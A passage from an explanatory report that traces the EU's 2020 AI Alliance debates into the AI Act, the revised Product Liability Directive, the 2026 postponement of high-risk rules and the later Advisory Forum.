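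- Borghetti opposed national regimes that applied only to AI.

An unnamed speaker also said that strict liability for high-risk systems "may be appropriate" but would need a very careful study of each country's law. The clearest supporter of strict liability did not want to tie it to high risk, and the industry representative accepted it only as an exception. The summary therefore overstates the consensus recorded in the event report, though the panel may have agreed on more than the report includes.

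### The requirements

The panel on requirements generally liked the White Paper's list, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University said that people working on AI now wanted to see it put into practice. Rossi thought that people who work with an AI system need to understand why it makes a recommendation. Paul Lukowicz of the German Research Center for AI disagreed in part, saying that a doctor may not need an explanation if the system states how certain it is.

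The Commission wanted developers of high-risk AI to use "sufficiently representative" data to prevent discrimination. But according to Aphaia's account, Lukowicz also explained that bias often comes from data that represent the world accurately, because the world contains discrimination. For example, if a company's managers had favoured men, recruitment software trained on an accurate record of its past hiring would learn to favour men too.

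Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at TU Delft, doubted that human oversight would work as easily as the Commission hoped. The White Paper had described several forms of oversight, and according to Aphaia, she found weaknesses in three of them. When a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, the checking takes a lot of time, and people tend to accept a computer's suggestions and ignore evidence against them. When a person reviews decisions afterwards, someone has to request the review, and customers may lack the time or knowledge to do so. When a person watches the system in order to stop it in an emergency, they lose track of the situation and cannot take over quickly. She concluded that some systems should not be used at all.

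The audience asked how many levels of risk there should be. The panel thought that defining a single high-risk class was hard enough and that two levels would be a good start. This view was closer to the White Paper than to Viola's pyramid or the five German levels.

### Conformity assessment and standards

The Commission wanted high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they could go on the market. This assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements and is already mandatory for many goods under EU law. Kilian Gross, the Commission official who moderated the workshop, explained that an independent body can carry it out, and that a national authority confirms the body is competent. In other cases the provider assesses its own product.

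Kathrin Watson of the engineering company Bosch would have accepted self-assessment for simple, low-risk tasks and an independent check for high-risk AI, even though Bosch would have to pay for the checks. She also asked for a careful definition of high-risk. The plenary panel had been less united about enforcement in general. Some speakers wanted a new EU body to keep countries from applying the rules differently, while others thought it was too early to create one without knowing exactly what it would oversee.

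Independent assessors need criteria to judge AI systems against. Standards for physical safety already existed, though Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland considered them incomplete for AI. Effects on fundamental rights were harder to assess. Clara Neppel said that her engineering association, IEEE, was trying out a certification programme with criteria for transparency, accountability and bias. She suggested that the Commission begin with public services, because people cannot switch to another provider.

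Patrick Bezombes, who coordinated AI standards at the French standards body AFNOR, thought experts could turn the assessment list into standards quickly. He estimated five to eight years for immature topics such as explainability, which needed more research before anyone could start on a standard. At that pace, a law requiring high-risk AI to be explainable could take effect well before assessors had an agreed way to check for this. Bezombes also expected a standard for how companies manage AI, and warned that small firms would need help with the cost.

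## What became of the debates in law and in the forum, 2021 to 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, six months after the online assembly. The member states' governments and the European Parliament spent three years amending it, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators had chosen. The Act settles most of what speakers had disputed in 2019 and 2020, although the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

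### High-risk AI

The Commission dropped the sector-based test. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk in either of two cases:

1. It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that comes under the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an independent check before sale. AI in surgical robots is an example.
2. Its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

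Software that sorts job applications is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, whoever the employer is.

The two cases roughly match the physical and social risks that Christiane Wendehorst distinguished in 2020. Annex III includes staff management, university admissions and credit scoring, all of which she mentioned. It leaves out personalised prices, except in life and health insurance, so an online shop that sets a separate price for each customer is still not using high-risk AI.

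The negotiators also narrowed the list. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself and has to document it. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so most software for ranking job applicants remains high-risk.

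### Scoring and biometric identification

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, which was the subject of the expert group's firmest recommendation in 2019. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities, as Rugani notes, but Article 5(1)(c) of the final Act also covers companies.

The ban applies only if a score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the original data, or to treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. This largely answers The Verge's question about lenders. A bank that uses payment history to decide on a loan is normally outside the ban, although its software is high-risk. It might well be breaking the law if it marked people down for their hobbies.

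On facial recognition, the White Paper consultation had produced no majority. According to Rugani, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, 29% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it there, and 20% wanted more conditions. The Act combines these positions. Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with three exceptions:

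- searching for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction and human trafficking
- preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A country must first pass a law allowing such uses. The police then need permission from a court or an independent authority each time, though in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours.

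Ella Jakubowska, who had wanted outright bans, got part of what she asked for. She had worried that cameras would keep people away from lawful protests, but the ban does not cover identification from recordings. Under Article 26(10), the police may search recorded footage for a suspect if they request permission within 48 hours and the search has some link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The ban may therefore do little to reassure a demonstrator who fears being recognised the next day. Lie detectors for migrants, which she had also criticised, remain legal, because Annex III only classes them as high-risk. The border gates supported by Christoph Busch, who had opposed any prohibition, also remain legal, because Annex III exempts systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

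### Requirements and checks

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk AI and follow the White Paper's list fairly closely. Some details match criticisms from 2020. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their data as well as use representative data, which fits Paul Lukowicz's point that data can accurately record an unfair world. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Aimee van Wynsberghe had described this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it. Article 13 requires only that users can interpret a system's output, not the full explainability that Raja Chatila had considered impossible.

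The rules on conformity assessment are more lenient than some companies had been ready to accept. Kathrin Watson of Bosch, for example, had accepted independent checks for high-risk AI in general. Under *Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's help site, providers assess their own systems for every use in Annex III except biometrics, so a maker of recruitment software checks its own product. Providers of biometric systems may also assess themselves if they have fully applied official standards, but otherwise they need an independent body. The Commission can later require outside checks for the other Annex III uses. Products under Annex I follow the procedures of their own safety laws.

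The Ethics Guidelines appear in recital 27 of the AI Act. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties, and this one describes the seven requirements as non-binding principles and encourages developers to apply them. The Act's articles make several of them binding in another form for high-risk AI, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. Article 95 mostly leaves environmental well-being to voluntary codes of conduct.

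### The postponement

The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

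The law's recitals give two main reasons, which are that the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one that August. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers how providers manage quality. At the 2020 assembly Patrick Bezombes had expected only the immature topics to take five to eight years, but six years later that looks like the better estimate for all of them.

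The delay matters more because a provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The postponement gives companies another 16 months to put recruitment software on the market under the old conditions. Access Now had complained in 2019 that the EU was putting deployment ahead of safeguards.

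### Liability

The 2020 liability workshop found that it was unclear whether software was a "product" and that victims had difficulty proving what had gone wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, addresses both problems. Article 4 counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but under Article 9 a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Article 10 lets the court presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Most of the speakers had disliked the ten-year time limit. It remains, but rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

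As Bernhard Koch had wanted, the EU created no special regime for AI here. The manufacturer is liable without fault, whether or not the system is high-risk.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by biased software. In September 2022 the Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law still governs how claimants prove fault, a problem that Jean-Sébastien Borghetti described in 2020.

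As of early December 2026, the main dates are as follows:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring and real-time identification by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold after this date | 9 December 2026 |
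| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

### Did the assemblies influence the law?

The end of the sector-based test is the most likely effect of the 2020 assembly. Several speakers attacked the test in October, and by the following April the Commission had dropped it. But the Commission could have heard the same objection elsewhere. It already knew the proposals of Wendehorst's German commission, and it had the replies to its consultation. A week before the assembly, the member states' heads of government had also called for a clear definition of high-risk AI.

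Ideas could also reach the law through Parliament. On 20 October 2020, eleven days after the assembly, it adopted resolutions asking the Commission for laws on AI ethics and on liability. Iban García del Blanco, who had spoken at the assembly, was responsible for the ethics resolution. Its annex listed recruitment, the assessment of students and the granting of loans as high-risk uses, and all three are now in Annex III. The resolution's annex also kept a list of high-risk sectors, so the idea of dropping that list probably did not come from Parliament. The liability resolution called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which the EU has not adopted.

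Some participants also had several chances to influence the Commission. Ursula Pachl and Andrea Renda, for example, spoke at both assemblies and were members of the expert group. If the Commission took up one of their ideas, it is hard to say whether an assembly or the group's work led it to do so.

According to Rugani, the AI Alliance "literally steered" the expert group, and the consultation on the draft Ethics Guidelines made the experts more ambitious. Concrete changes, such as the new requirement on society and the environment, support the second claim. The first is weaker because it rests on the Commission's statement of the forum's purpose, which doesn't show what the forum achieved.

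On the AI Act, Rugani calls the forum's role in the White Paper consultation "crucial". Replies came through both an online questionnaire and the AI Alliance, but Rugani does not separate them, so the forum's share is unknown. The Commission's explanation of its 2021 proposal is better evidence. In it, the Commission says that the requirements for high-risk AI derive from the Ethics Guidelines and mentions the trial by organisations. This connects the law to the Brussels assembly, where the trial began, though the Commission had an interest in showing that it had listened. Rugani does not trace any provision to a debate at either assembly.

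In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) tests the link between consultation and law more systematically. Lake began with 440 position papers from the 2020 consultation and removed those that were too short or not in English, which left 326. A program then used keywords to assign sentences in these papers to themes such as fundamental rights or innovation. Lake grouped papers with similar priorities into six clusters and measured the same themes in the White Paper and the final Act.

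Themes of governance and regulation grew by far the most between the two documents, while innovation and liability shrank. The technical governance cluster lost the least similarity to the official text, the industry and innovation clusters lost the most, and the rights cluster was in between. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry cluster, so this result is some evidence against the view that business simply got its way. Lake's explanation is that a demand survives if lawyers can turn it into an enforceable duty, regardless of who makes it or how many others agree.

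The method is too crude to show this, though it may be right. The keywords for governance include "regulation", the term used for the Act throughout its own text, so some of the growth may only reflect the type of document. The program counted one sentence as a belief about markets because it mentioned the Catalan Competition Authority. A simpler explanation for the decline of liability is that the Commission dealt with it in separate directives. The main text of the thesis puts the share of sentences the program classified at about 9%, while the appendix implies roughly half. Lake does not claim to show causation, and comparing only the first and last documents cannot show who changed what in between. The chapter on general-purpose models, for example, came from the member states and Parliament during the negotiations and had no counterpart in the White Paper.

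### The forum after 2020

The AI Alliance held its third assembly, titled "High-Level Conference on AI", in Slovenia on 14 and 15 September 2021. Rugani reports more than 80 speakers and about 2,000 participants. The fourth was held in Madrid on 16 and 17 November 2023, again jointly with the government holding the Council presidency. In April 2025 a European Commission page still announced the Madrid assembly as a future event, which suggests that nobody was maintaining the forum very carefully by then.

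On 8 October 2025 the Commission replaced the AI Alliance forum with the Apply AI Alliance. *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies* describes the new alliance as a coordination forum for stakeholders and policymakers. Rugani had hoped the old forum would become a permanent place to discuss, among other things, which AI systems to prohibit, but the new one mainly aims to get more organisations to use AI. Commission departments hold yearly sector workshops on obstacles such as high costs and poor data, and the results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act.

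Anyone can still join the forum and post, but only organisations that sign up to a "Stakeholders' Catalogue" can be considered for the workshops. The catalogue is open only to organisations from Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and signing up does not guarantee an invitation. One European Commission page requires organisations to be "based" in these countries, and another requires them to be "headquartered" there. Under the stricter second wording, IBM, Amazon and Cambridge University, which all had speakers at the 2020 assembly, could not sign up.

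Advice on the AI Act itself is now the job of a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which Article 67 created. Applications closed in September 2025, but little happened for months afterwards. On 29 April 2026, thirty organisations and five individuals complained about the delay and the lack of information in a letter published by ECNL (2026), a legal organisation that supports civil society. The signatories included Access Now, BEUC, European Digital Rights and Homo Digitalis, all of which had taken part in the earlier debates. They wrote that without the forum, influence depended on having contacts in Brussels. The letter was addressed to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, who had collected the AI Alliance's first comments for the expert group in 2018.

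The Commission announced the forum's members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). It had chosen 174 from more than 700 applicants. ECNL welcomed the start in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) but objected that only 36 members, about a fifth, represented non-profit organisations. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The figure supports ECNL's worry that groups defending the public interest could be outvoted, but it does not prove a breach, because academics can also count as non-commercial.

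The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* says that the Commission aimed for a balance of gender, geography and expertise. Its *AI Advisory Forum* adds that the members elect their own co-chairs and vote on their own rules, so they can settle some of ECNL's concerns themselves. They could do nothing about the delay, since the forum first met on 19 June 2026, three days after Parliament voted to postpone the high-risk rules.
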